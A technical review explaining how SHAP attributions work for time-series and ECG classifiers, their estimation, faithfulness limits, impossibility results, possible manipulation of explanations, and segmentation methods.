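# SHAP explanations of time-series classifiers: how reliable they are and whether they can be manipulated

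## How SHAP assigns credit in a time-series classifier

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It divides the prediction among the parts of the input, giving each a number, called its attribution, that measures how much it raised or lowered the model's output. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), building on a rule for sharing a joint payoff that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

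A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, and a time-series classifier is a model that assigns such a sequence to a class. A common example is a model that labels an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin, as normal or abnormal. In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) explain a neural network that distinguishes normal recordings from those of patients with a heart attack. Ten seconds of ECG from twelve leads (channels), at 500 measurements a second, contain 60,000 numbers. The classifier turns them into one score, such as 0.9 for "abnormal", but the score alone doesn't show which numbers mattered.

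Doctors care about explanations because a model's high score can rest on the wrong evidence. The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* says physicians may hesitate to act on a prediction if they cannot tell whether the model relies on real heart activity or on artifacts and quirks of one dataset. Engineers want to catch this problem before a model is deployed. A classifier that has learned the electrical hum of one hospital's machine will fail at the next hospital, and attributions concentrated on the hum would reveal the fault. Explanations are also becoming part of the paperwork for auditors. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* calls explainability a practical requirement for regulatory approval, but adds that clinicians mostly take such displays as reassurance and seldom change a patient's care because of them. In *Signal or noise?*,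 Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) object that researchers rarely test attributions beyond a few illustrative examples, and so assume that an explanation that looks right is right.

### The Shapley value

Shapley's problem concerned players who earn something together and must split it. In SHAP the players are parts of the input, such as time points, stretches of the recording or whole leads. A coalition is a set of players left visible while the others stay hidden, and its payoff is the model's output on that partly hidden input. The attribution of player $i$ is

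$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ players, $S$ is a coalition of $|S|$ players that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the players in $S$ are visible. The square bracket is the change in output when $i$ joins $S$. The exclamation mark means factorial ($3! = 3\times2\times1$). The fraction is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$ when all players are revealed one by one in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in output when $i$ is revealed, over all possible orders.

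Take a recording cut into three segments, A, B and C. The classifier's abnormal score is 0.9 if A and B are both visible and 0.1 otherwise. Four coalitions leave A out:

| Coalition before A joins | Weight | Score before | Score after | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.133 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.267 |

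The last column adds up to 0.4, which is A's attribution. B affects the score in the same way as A, so it also gets 0.4. C never changes the score, so it gets 0. The three attributions sum to 0.8, the difference between the score of the full recording (0.9) and the score with everything hidden (0.1).

That last equality, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, holds for every model. They prove that Shapley's rule is the only additive rule that satisfies it along with two other properties: a part that is missing from the input gets no credit, and if a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the part's attribution does not fall. But the proof assumes that the payoffs $v(S)$ are given, and a classifier does not define payoffs for partly hidden recordings, so someone has to construct them.

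### Choosing the players

A player can be as small as one measurement. *RT-AFNet*, a study of a model that detects atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), reports a SHAP value for each time step of the ECG. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the successive deflections of a heartbeat that a cardiologist reads, which are the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave. It also treats the patient's age and sex as players, so the waveform and the patient data are scored on the same scale. Papillon and colleagues compare time windows, spatial units such as leads or body joints, and cells that combine the two. Their walking data has 17 joints and 4 windows, which make 68 cells.

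Dividing the series differently can change a segment's attribution even if that segment stays the same. Suppose segment B is cut in two and the model needs both halves. Three players are now jointly necessary, so the 0.8 is split three ways. A's attribution drops from 0.4 to about 0.27, and B's two halves together receive 0.53, although the classifier and the recording have not changed. Attributions for different sets of players are therefore not directly comparable. Methods for choosing the segments are a separate field of research.

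### Filling in what is hidden

Most classifiers need a complete input, so hiding a segment means replacing it with other values, called the fill-in. The simplest fill-ins are zeros or an average, and neither is neutral. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show the problem with zeros using a small linear model based on height, weight and gender. Being male gets an attribution of zero when men are coded as 0, but −10 in an otherwise equivalent model where men are coded as 1. On an ECG, a stretch of zeros is a flat line, which itself conveys information to a doctor.

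The usual remedy is to draw fill-ins from real examples, and there are two ways to do it. The marginal game ignores the visible part of the input when it chooses the fill-in:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_S$ is the visible part of the recording, $X_{\bar S}$ is a random draw for the hidden part and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over draws. The conditional game draws only values that are likely given the visible part:

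$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The two games agree when the parts of the input are statistically independent. Neighbouring stretches of a heartbeat are strongly dependent, so the games can give them quite different credit. Suppose that in the three-segment example C always mirrors A, and that the abnormal shapes are rare. In the conditional game, a visible C is then enough to restore a hidden A. The score reaches 0.9 when B is visible together with either A or C, and stays near 0.1 otherwise. Averaging over the six orders gives B about 0.53 and A and C about 0.13 each, so C gets credit even though the classifier does not use it.

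Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional game. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they approximated them by treating the inputs as independent, which gives the marginal game. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that SHAP should be defined by the marginal game instead, because dropping an input to a model is an intervention on that input and should not carry information about the others.

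Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the purpose, and they support this with two experiments using linear models on tabular data. In the first, a model predicts loan default. Resetting an applicant's features to their averages in the order of the marginal attributions lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional attributions. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determine a simulated response to a drug. The conditional attributions recovered more of the true genes because they spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model had skipped. In a mortality model trained without body-mass index, the conditional attributions still gave body-mass index credit because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference.

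For someone checking what a classifier uses, that is a reason to choose the marginal game, but it produces unrealistic inputs. Joining half of one patient's heartbeat to half of another's may create a jump that no heart produces, and the jump can change the model's score. Conditional fill-ins avoid this only if the model that generates them is good, and Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that this is hard to verify. Menadjiev and colleagues say that the fill-in frequently dominates the explanation of a time series.

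The term "marginal game" can refer to two different calculations. The standard method runs the model on many filled-in copies and averages the predictions. Papillon and colleagues average the fill-ins first and run the model once. These can give different results if, for example, a classifier reacts to spikes in either direction. It scores a fill-in with an upward spike and another with a downward spike as abnormal, but their average is a flat line, which may get a low score.

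### Choosing the background data and the output

The examples that supply the fill-ins are called the background data. SHAP's attributions explain the difference between this recording's score and the average background score, so they depend on which examples are chosen. Chen, Covert and colleagues use mortality risk as an example. When the background is older men, an older man's attributions show why his risk differs from that of his peers, but they would also reflect his age if the background were the whole population. *GRAIL* uses normal patients as the background by default, so each attribution is part of the difference between the recording's score and the average for normal patients.

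In the earlier example, if every background recording has segment A's abnormal shape but not segment B's, hiding A changes nothing because the fill-in puts the same shape back. A's attribution then falls from 0.4 to 0, and B's rises to 0.8.

SHAP attributions also depend on which of the classifier's outputs they explain. A classifier usually computes a raw score and converts it to a probability. For two classes, the raw score is often the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "abnormal" divided by the probability of "normal". In log-odds, A and B would each get about 2.2 instead of 0.4. A step from 0.50 to 0.60 in probability is ten times as large as a step from 0.98 to 0.99, but in log-odds the first step is 0.41 and the second is 0.70. A segment that matters only when the model is already nearly certain can therefore rank low in probability and high in log-odds. With several classes,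 each class has its own score and attributions, and there are competing rules for combining them.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put these decisions into a ten-item checklist for published studies. The items include the output explained, the players, the background, the fill-in rule and the number of samples. They consider a Shapley value underdetermined if it is reported without its fill-in rule, and the examples above support this view.

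### Estimating the values

The formula runs over every coalition. Each player is either visible or hidden, so $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions, and each added player doubles the work. Twelve segments need 4,096 scores, which are easy to compute, and twenty need about a million. The 68 cells of the walking data would need about $3\times10^{20}$, and treating each measurement of an ECG as a player is infeasible. In practice, SHAP programs estimate the credit values unless the model has a special form, such as a linear formula or a set of decision trees, that permits a shortcut.

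Permutation sampling starts with every player hidden, reveals them in a random order, and credits each with the change it causes. It repeats this with new orders and averages the results. In the order C, A, B, the whole 0.8 goes to B. In the reverse order, B, A, C, it goes to A, and the average of the two runs is the exact answer. Real classifiers need many more runs, but pairing each random order with its reverse still helps. Chen, Covert and colleagues cite evidence that this does nearly as well as far more elaborate schemes.

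KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method that Lundberg and Lee proposed, treats the task as a regression. It scores a sample of coalitions and fits a sum to the results, with one coefficient per player. The coefficients are the attributions. The fit gives a coalition the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. With twenty players, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.05 and a coalition of ten about one millionth, so each nearly empty or nearly full coalition counts for far more than one of middling size. With all coalitions included, the regression returns the exact Shapley values. With a sample, the result varies from run to run. Covert (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that the original method has a negligible bias and much less variance than an unbiased alternative, and developed ways to attach uncertainty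 estimates and detect when the values have settled.

No sampling method converges fastest on every dataset. Chen, Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP with paired coalitions converged fastest on tables with 10 and 79 features. On a table with 280 features, methods that took more samples for the features with the most variable contributions converged faster. The tests used tree models and no time series, but a long recording cut into many segments resembles the 280-feature table more than the smaller ones.

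Gradient SHAP only works on models with gradients, chiefly neural networks. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input value changes. The method picks a random background example, then a random point on the straight line from that example to the recording. It computes the gradient at that point and multiplies it by the difference between the recording and the background example. The attribution is the average of this product over many draws, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes. Given enough draws, the attributions add up to the recording's score minus the average background score. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) derives this property for expected gradients, the method underlying Gradient SHAP.

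Gradient SHAP can divide the same total differently from the Shapley values. It never hides a segment. It builds instead on Integrated Gradients, a path method that *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) traces to Aumann–Shapley, a relative of the Shapley value. Let $a$ and $b$ describe how far segments A and B have moved from the background (0) to the recording (1), and let the score be $0.1+0.8a^2b$. Hiding either segment gives 0.1 and showing both gives 0.9, as before, so the Shapley values are still 0.4 and 0.4. Following the gradients along the straight line from background to recording gives A 0.53 and B 0.27, which also sum to 0.8.

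Arends and colleagues compared attribution methods on ECG classifiers for nine diagnoses. Gradient SHAP's heatmaps correlated at 0.96 with those of a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, while DeepLiftSHAP's correlations with other methods in the same family went as low as 0.34. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP" alone which quantity a chart shows.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

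Researchers call attributions faithful when they match what the model uses, but they measure the match in ways that can disagree.

Numerical accuracy is how closely an estimate matches the exact Shapley value. Papillon and colleagues measure it by constructing data whose distribution they know, computing the exact answer for each game, and comparing each method's estimate with that answer. A perfect result shows that the arithmetic is right for the chosen players, fill-in and output, but not that those choices were sensible.

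A deletion test instead measures whether removing the highly ranked parts changes the prediction. Arends and colleagues replaced the top-ranked points of each ECG with values interpolated from their neighbours, plus some noise, until 30% of the points had changed. They tracked the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It began above 0.95 for every diagnosis and fell to about 0.65 with DeepLiftSHAP's ranking. SmoothGrad, a gradient method not based on Shapley values, did better by this measure, since its ranking lowered the AUROC to about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

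Exact Shapley values need not predict the result of a deletion. In the running example, A's attribution is 0.4, but hiding A alone lowers the output by the full 0.8, and hiding B afterwards changes nothing. The deletion test also needs its own fill-in for the hidden values, which brings back all the earlier difficulties. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) describes replacement values that happen to resemble the features of one class. Faithfulness depends on the fill-in more generally, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that it varies significantly with how a Shapley method defines its payoffs.

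Researchers can test whether an attribution finds the pattern that separates the classes by planting a pattern in artificial data and checking whether the highest attributions fall on it. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), a study of time series with several channels, uses this test alongside a deletion test, because a deletion test has no known correct answer to compare against. The paper acknowledges that its planted patterns have the same shape as its players, which may favour its method.

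An explanation can fail this last test because of what the classifier learned. If two waves differ between healthy and sick patients and the classifier has learned only one of them, a correct explanation of the classifier will omit the other. A correct explanation can also credit a feature that has no statistical association with the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) discusses such features, called suppressor variables, which still help a model, for instance by cancelling noise. If an ECG channel recorded only the patient's breathing, a classifier could subtract it from the others to get a cleaner heartbeat. Crediting that channel would describe the model correctly but would mislead a doctor who took the credit as a sign of disease.

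### Where an attacker can intervene

An attack on an explanation is a deliberate change that makes it misleading. The steps from recording to chart offer four places for one.

- **The model.** Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, consider a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier and must let regulators probe it first. The company builds a model that behaves differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates. Their experiments use tables of data.
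- **The background data.** Whoever supplies the comparison examples can move credit from one player to another while the model stays untouched, as the shift from A to B showed.
- **The input.** Small changes to a recording may leave the prediction almost as it was and alter the attributions a great deal. Sarpong and Commey summarise constructions of this kind for gradient-based explainers, which is weaker evidence about KernelSHAP.
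- **The reported outputs.** A model's owner may return false scores to an auditor's queries, or edit the finished attributions. Checking the total is little protection: a report that gives A nothing and B 0.8 still adds up.

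## Different classifiers with the same SHAP values

The classifier in the earlier example scores a recording 0.9 if segments A and B are both visible and 0.1 otherwise, and SHAP gives A and B 0.4 each. A second classifier scores 0.9 if at least one of the two segments is visible and 0.1 if both are hidden. Revealing A raises this score by 0.8 if B is still hidden and by nothing if B is already visible. Each case occurs in half of the orders in which the segments can be revealed, so SHAP again gives A 0.4, and likewise B.

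The two charts look identical, but the classifiers behave differently. Hiding segment A alone lowers the first classifier's score from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the second's at 0.9. A doctor therefore can't use the attributions to find out whether a burst of noise over segment A would change the diagnosis.

Many other classifiers produce the same chart. Suppose A or B alone gives a score of $0.1+t$. A raises the score by $t$ if it is added first and by $0.8-t$ if it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.4 for any $t$. The "and" classifier has $t=0$ and the "or" classifier has $t=0.8$. At $t=0.4$, each segment adds 0.4 whether or not the other is present.

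### How much the attributions leave out

With $n$ players and a fixed score for the fully hidden input, the scores of the other $2^n-1$ coalitions can vary freely, but SHAP reduces them to $n$ numbers. The scores can therefore change in $2^n-1-n$ independent ways without changing any SHAP value, which is 4 ways for three players and 1,013 for ten.

The changes that leave SHAP values the same have a simple form, which *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses in a proof. We can choose any group of two or more players and add the same bonus to the score of every coalition that contains exactly one of them. In a random order, each member of the group is as likely to come first among them, which gains the bonus, as second, which loses it, so the two effects cancel on average. The "or" classifier is the "and" classifier plus a bonus of 0.8 for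 the group of A and B.

The loss affects rankings too. One way to judge a ranking is to reveal the players in that order and add up the scores along the way, which favors rankings that raise the score early. Li and colleagues prove that, with three or more players, games with the same Shapley values can have entirely different best orderings. In the "and" classifier, the best orderings reveal A and B first and the unused segment C last. Another classifier scores 0.95 when exactly one of A and B is visible and 0.9 when both are. Its attributions are still 0.4, 0.4 and 0, but its best orderings put C in the middle, because revealing the second of A and B lowers the score. No rule that uses only the attributions can pick a best ordering for both classifiers.

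For that last classifier, a wrong ordering loses only 0.05, though larger bonuses increase the loss. Li and colleagues also built two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking is the best possible for each game but the worst possible for their sum. This matters to anyone who adds up the attributions of several models to explain their combined score. The alternatives that Li and colleagues propose do not add up across games in this way. In tests with tree models on 12 tabular datasets, one of these alternatives or an older method of the same type ranked the features best on ten. Many of the margins were small, and no method was best on all 12 datasets.

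### Predicting the effect of a small change

People also use attributions to guess what would happen if an input changed slightly, for example whether a taller wave would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this guess can be no better than chance. Their theorem covers any explainer with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the score minus the background average, as in Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy.
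- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its present value, with some background data outside the neighbourhood of interest. Finally, it assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough if the chosen behaviour is itself made of straight-line pieces.

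Suppose a model's only feature is the height of a wave, and it gives a score of 0.6 when the height is 1.0 millivolt. By completeness, the attribution is 0.6 minus the average background score. Most of the background consists of other heights, so changing the model's scores at those heights can make the attribution zero, large or negative. These changes don't affect the scores near 1.0 millivolt, which may rise, fall or stay flat as the height increases. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

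Someone who sees only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of choosing correctly between, for example, "rising" and "falling". For any rule they use, the worst-case success rates on rising models and on falling models add up to at most 1, the same total a coin flip achieves.

This result concerns the worst model in a large class, and training might rarely produce such models. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight tabular or image datasets, none of them time series. They moved single features by up to 10% of their range and compared the changes in output with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at predicting whether raising a feature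 would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to it at all. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on the simpler tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images.

Linear models are an exception. A feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). A below-average feature with a negative coefficient gets a positive SHAP value, so a positive value does not mean that increasing the feature increases the output. But a reader who knows the average can recover the coefficient by dividing the SHAP value by the difference, unless the difference is zero.

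### Credit for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compare SHAP with a logic-based definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee.

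Their main example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It works like an alarm with a mute switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds if the switch is off and exactly one sensor is high. In the case being explained, the switch is off, all three sensors are low and the alarm is silent. The switch is irrelevant here, because the alarm stays silent with all sensors low whether or not someone presses mute. Yet SHAP gives the switch 0.1719 and each sensor −0.1198, so the irrelevant feature gets the largest value. This happens because SHAP also counts coalitions in which the sensors are hidden. With all four features hidden, the alarm sounds in 3 of 16 cases, and revealing only that the switch is off raises this to 3 of 8.

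A relevant feature can also get a SHAP value of 0. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, use a model with two features that outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, the output is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on the second. For an input with both features at 1, only a change to the first can alter the output. Revealing the first feature before the second raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, but revealing it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. SHAP averages these two changes, which cancel, so the first feature gets 0 while the second gets 0.25.

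The SHAP values in these results are exact, so estimation error does not affect them. The choice between the marginal and conditional games does not affect them either, because both games give the same values here, where the features are independent.

To see how common the problem is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, with 16 inputs each. Their counts give these rates:

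| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets credit | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all others | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The worst errors are much rarer when counted per prediction than per function. The survey also gives every possible function equal weight, which training does not, so its rates don't carry over to real classifiers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can also outrank a relevant one with any number of yes-or-no features above four. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, add examples with other kinds of features and with several classes.

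### Average contribution and guaranteed predictions

Defenders of SHAP can argue that the credit given to the mute switch is justified, because having the switch off makes the alarm more likely on average, and a Shapley value measures an average over coalitions. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal game in these terms, as the effect of setting the visible features to their present values. The credit is also consistent with Shapley's rules, which assign zero to a player that changes nothing in any coalition, because the switch changes the result in several.

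That reply is correct, but accepting it means giving up a common reading of the chart. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a claim from an earlier paper on Shapley explanations that any effect a feature might have on the output would show in its contribution. The two-feature model is a counterexample, because the only feature that can change its output gets a contribution of zero.

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the value function, the rule that assigns a value to each coalition of features. In their strictest version, a coalition's value is 1 if its visible features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. Each of the three sensors then gets a Shapley value of 1/3, and the mute switch gets 0. They prove that under this rule a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

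However, the repair does not restore the lost information. A and B each still get 1/2 in both the "and" classifier, where only the two together guarantee the label "abnormal", and the "or" classifier, where either is enough. The strict version can also be hard to compute, even for some types of model whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed quickly. For an ECG, the guarantee would have to hold for every possible signal in the hidden segments, including signals that no heart produces.

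A version that takes less computation sets each coalition's value to the probability that the prediction stays the same, and it needs only a small change to the SHAP software. On six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs, the standard software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified software never did. The change doesn't help with the alarm, because with only two possible outputs, the probability of keeping the prediction carries the same information as the average output, so the switch still ranks first.

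### Interaction values

The "and" and "or" classifiers differ in how A and B work together, and a separate number for the pair can record this. For two players, the Shapley interaction value is

$$v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing)$$

This quantity is 0.8 for the "and" classifier, where both segments are required, −0.8 for the "or" classifier, where either is enough, and 0 if the two segments' effects simply add. With more than two players, the method averages it over coalitions of the other players.

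There are several ways to fit such numbers into a full explanation. *InstaSHAP* (2025) traces the first interaction index to 1999 and notes that it dropped the requirement that the values add up to the prediction. Two later versions, the Shapley–Taylor index and n-Shapley values, restored that requirement in different ways. In this example, both give the "and" classifier 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.8 for the pair, and both give the "or" classifier 0.8, 0.8 and −0.8. The two versions can disagree when three or more players interact.

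*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that ordinary SHAP values recover a model in which no features interact. Adding pairwise values recovers a model whose interactions involve at most two features, and so on for larger groups. With three features, the pairwise values restore three of the four dimensions that ordinary SHAP values lose, but with ten features they restore only 45 of 1,013. Recovering everything requires as many numbers as there are coalitions of features. *SHAP-IQ* (2023), which presents a method for estimating interactions of any order, says that people would need further tools to make sense of so many.

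This choice is harder for time series, because neighbouring segments often carry the same evidence or are informative only in combination. Twelve segments form 66 pairs, which would fit on a chart, but the chart would only partly describe a heartbeat pattern that depends on three waves at once.

### Uses that survive

SHAP values still give a valid account of how one score differs from the background average, given the chosen players and fill-ins. They are also informative about a model whose features barely interact.

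Using SHAP values to discard features takes more care. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes a function of two features whose real data lie on a ring. The function depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring. This is possible because marginal SHAP also evaluates the function off the ring, where its values can cancel the feature's effect. For the same reason, models that agree on all real data can get different SHAP values.

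They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of data values that shuffling can produce, the function does not use the feature. They prove a similar result for KernelSHAP, where a small average on shuffled data means that the feature has little effect on the prediction. The method suits tables better than recordings. If every time point is a column, shuffling turns each ECG into noise, and a feature that affects the prediction only on noise would seem worth keeping.

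Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about a particular change by making the change and running the model again. SHAP can still help choose which segments to test. Once SHAP has been used to identify A and B, one more run with A hidden distinguishes the "and" classifier from the "or" classifier. The result of that run, like the attributions, depends on the values that replace the hidden segment.

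## Explaining segments instead of single time points

The earlier examples took segments A, B and C as given. In a real recording, someone has to choose them.

The main reason to group measurements is to reduce computation. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues) uses hospital records of 62 variables over 120 hours, or 7,440 values per patient. KernelSHAP can sample only a tiny fraction of the $2^{7440}$ coalitions. Merging every ten hours of a variable into one player reduced the number of players to 744 and the computing time by 80%.

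Grouping also makes the chart easier to read. Neighbouring measurements carry much of the same information, so Shapley's rule splits their joint credit into many small values, which grouping replaces with one value per segment. That value doesn't show which part of the segment mattered, or whether two parts had opposite effects. Nayebi and colleagues see this as an advantage because neighbouring points often get values that nearly cancel, and a segment value near zero then shows that the segment is unimportant. They are right if the small values are sampling noise. But if the rise of a wave really raises the score and its fall lowers it, the segment matters even though its value is near zero.

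### How four methods choose the players

WindowSHAP has three versions. The stationary version cuts each variable into windows of equal length. The sliding version moves a window along the series and, at each position, treats the inside and the outside as separate players. The dynamic version starts with the whole series as one window, halves any window whose attribution exceeds a threshold, and repeats until none does or the number of windows reaches a cap. For one patient's heart rate, the dynamic version stopped at two windows. The early one lowered the predicted risk of death, and the later one, with a faster pulse, raised it. But if a window's halves have opposite effects, its attribution can stay below the threshold, in which case the method never splits it.

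Nayebi and colleagues tested all three versions of WindowSHAP on recurrent networks (models that process a sequence step by step) trained on three hospital datasets. In deletion tests that measured how much the model's error grew, WindowSHAP matched or beat KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP in nearly every comparison. However, the team had tuned the window settings on each dataset, and KernelSHAP has no such settings.

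*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers from a history of logins, transactions and changes to account settings. A player can be one event, one feature across all events, or one feature of one event. TimeSHAP saves time by merging the oldest events into a single player. To find which events to merge, it splits the history into an older and a newer part, computes each part's exact attribution from four coalitions, and moves the split back in time until the older part's attribution falls below a tolerance.

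At the chosen tolerance, TimeSHAP's merging of older events shortened the median history from about 139 players to 14. A budget of 32,000 coalitions was then enough to compute exact values for 58% of histories, up from 10%. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviation of the attributions fell from 1.71 times their mean to 0.98 times, which is still large. The chart can't show which of the merged events mattered. Nayebi and colleagues object that the earliest points are not always the least important. If the decisive pattern comes early, the older part keeps a large attribution, so TimeSHAP can merge few points and saves little time.

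Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, reduce the game to two players, a window $w$ and everything outside it. Four scores then give the window's exact Shapley value:

$$\phi(w)=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus w)+v(w)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

Here $v(N)$ is the score of the full recording and $v(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything hidden. TSHAP slides the window along the series, divides each window's value by the window's length, and gives each time point the average of the results for the windows that contain it.

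The value is exact only for the two-player game. Suppose a classifier scores 0.9 if three segments are all visible and 0.1 otherwise. If each segment is taken in turn as the window, each gets a value of 0.4. These values add up to 1.2, although the score rose by only 0.8. If the three segments were separate players in one game, each would have a Shapley value of about 0.27.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested TSHAP on artificial series containing two waves, with a hand-written classifier that adds up the waves' frequencies. TSHAP explained 30 series in 6 seconds, while sliding WindowSHAP took 9 seconds and stationary WindowSHAP took 534. TSHAP and sliding WindowSHAP came about equally close to the intended answers. Only 49% of the points TSHAP marked as relevant were relevant, because a window that overlaps the edge of a wave also gives credit to the flat signal beside it. A second version joins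 neighbouring high-scoring windows into one region and computes a new value for it. This raised the share of marked points that were relevant to 95%, but lowered the share of relevant points found from 98% to 78%.

In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park group channels as well as time points. They use the training data to find channels that depend on one another statistically, then cut each group's part of the recording wherever the distribution of its values shifts. For a 12-lead ECG with 12,000 values, this leaves about 32 players. The chart no longer separates leads in the same group, such as V2 and V3. The method also chooses the cuts separately for each recording, so two patients' charts have no common segments to compare.

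### Eight ways of cutting a series

Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, tested how much the placement of the cuts matters. They compared equal-length segments with seven methods that search for places where the signal changes:

- **Binary segmentation** makes the most significant cut first and then repeats the search on both sides.
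- **Information gain** also works from the top down and picks the cuts that reduce entropy, a measure of disorder, the most.
- **Bottom-up segmentation** starts with many short pieces and merges similar neighbours.
- **Greedy Gaussian segmentation** looks for pieces that each fit a bell-curve distribution well.
- **KernelCPD** transforms the signal and looks for shifts in its mean.
- **ClaSP** trains a classifier to tell the two sides of each possible cut apart.
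- **NNSegment** cuts where neighbouring windows no longer resemble the same other part of the series.

The five datasets range from short movements to long records of starlight:

| Dataset | What it records | Channels | Length | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | Hand position while drawing a gun or pointing | 1 | 150 | 2 |
| UWAVE | Hand acceleration during gestures | 3 | 315 | 8 |
| EOG | Electrical signals around the eye | 2 | 1,250 | 12 |
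| KeplerLightCurves | Brightness of stars | 1 | 4,767 | 7 |
| MilitaryPress | Joint positions during a weightlifting exercise | 8 | 161 | 4 |

They trained four classifiers on each dataset: a random forest; QUANT, which also uses decision trees; MiniRocket, a linear model applied to the output of many filters; and ResNet, a neural network. They estimated the SHAP values by permutation sampling with two backgrounds, a series of zeros and the average of the training series.

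They scored the attributions with two deletion tests. One, InterpretTime, comes from *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022). It replaces points with random noise, in order of attribution, and measures the relative fall in the predicted class's probability. Of its two scores, AUCSE measures how well an explanation finds the most important points, while the F-score also takes account of the least important ones. InterpretTime uses only points with positive attributions.

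A model may fail on noisy input just because it was not trained on any. Turbé and colleagues guard against this by training their networks on partly noisy data. Papadeas and colleagues skipped this step because it made the classifiers other than neural networks less accurate. Instead, they tried four kinds of replacement values, two based on random noise and two based on averages.

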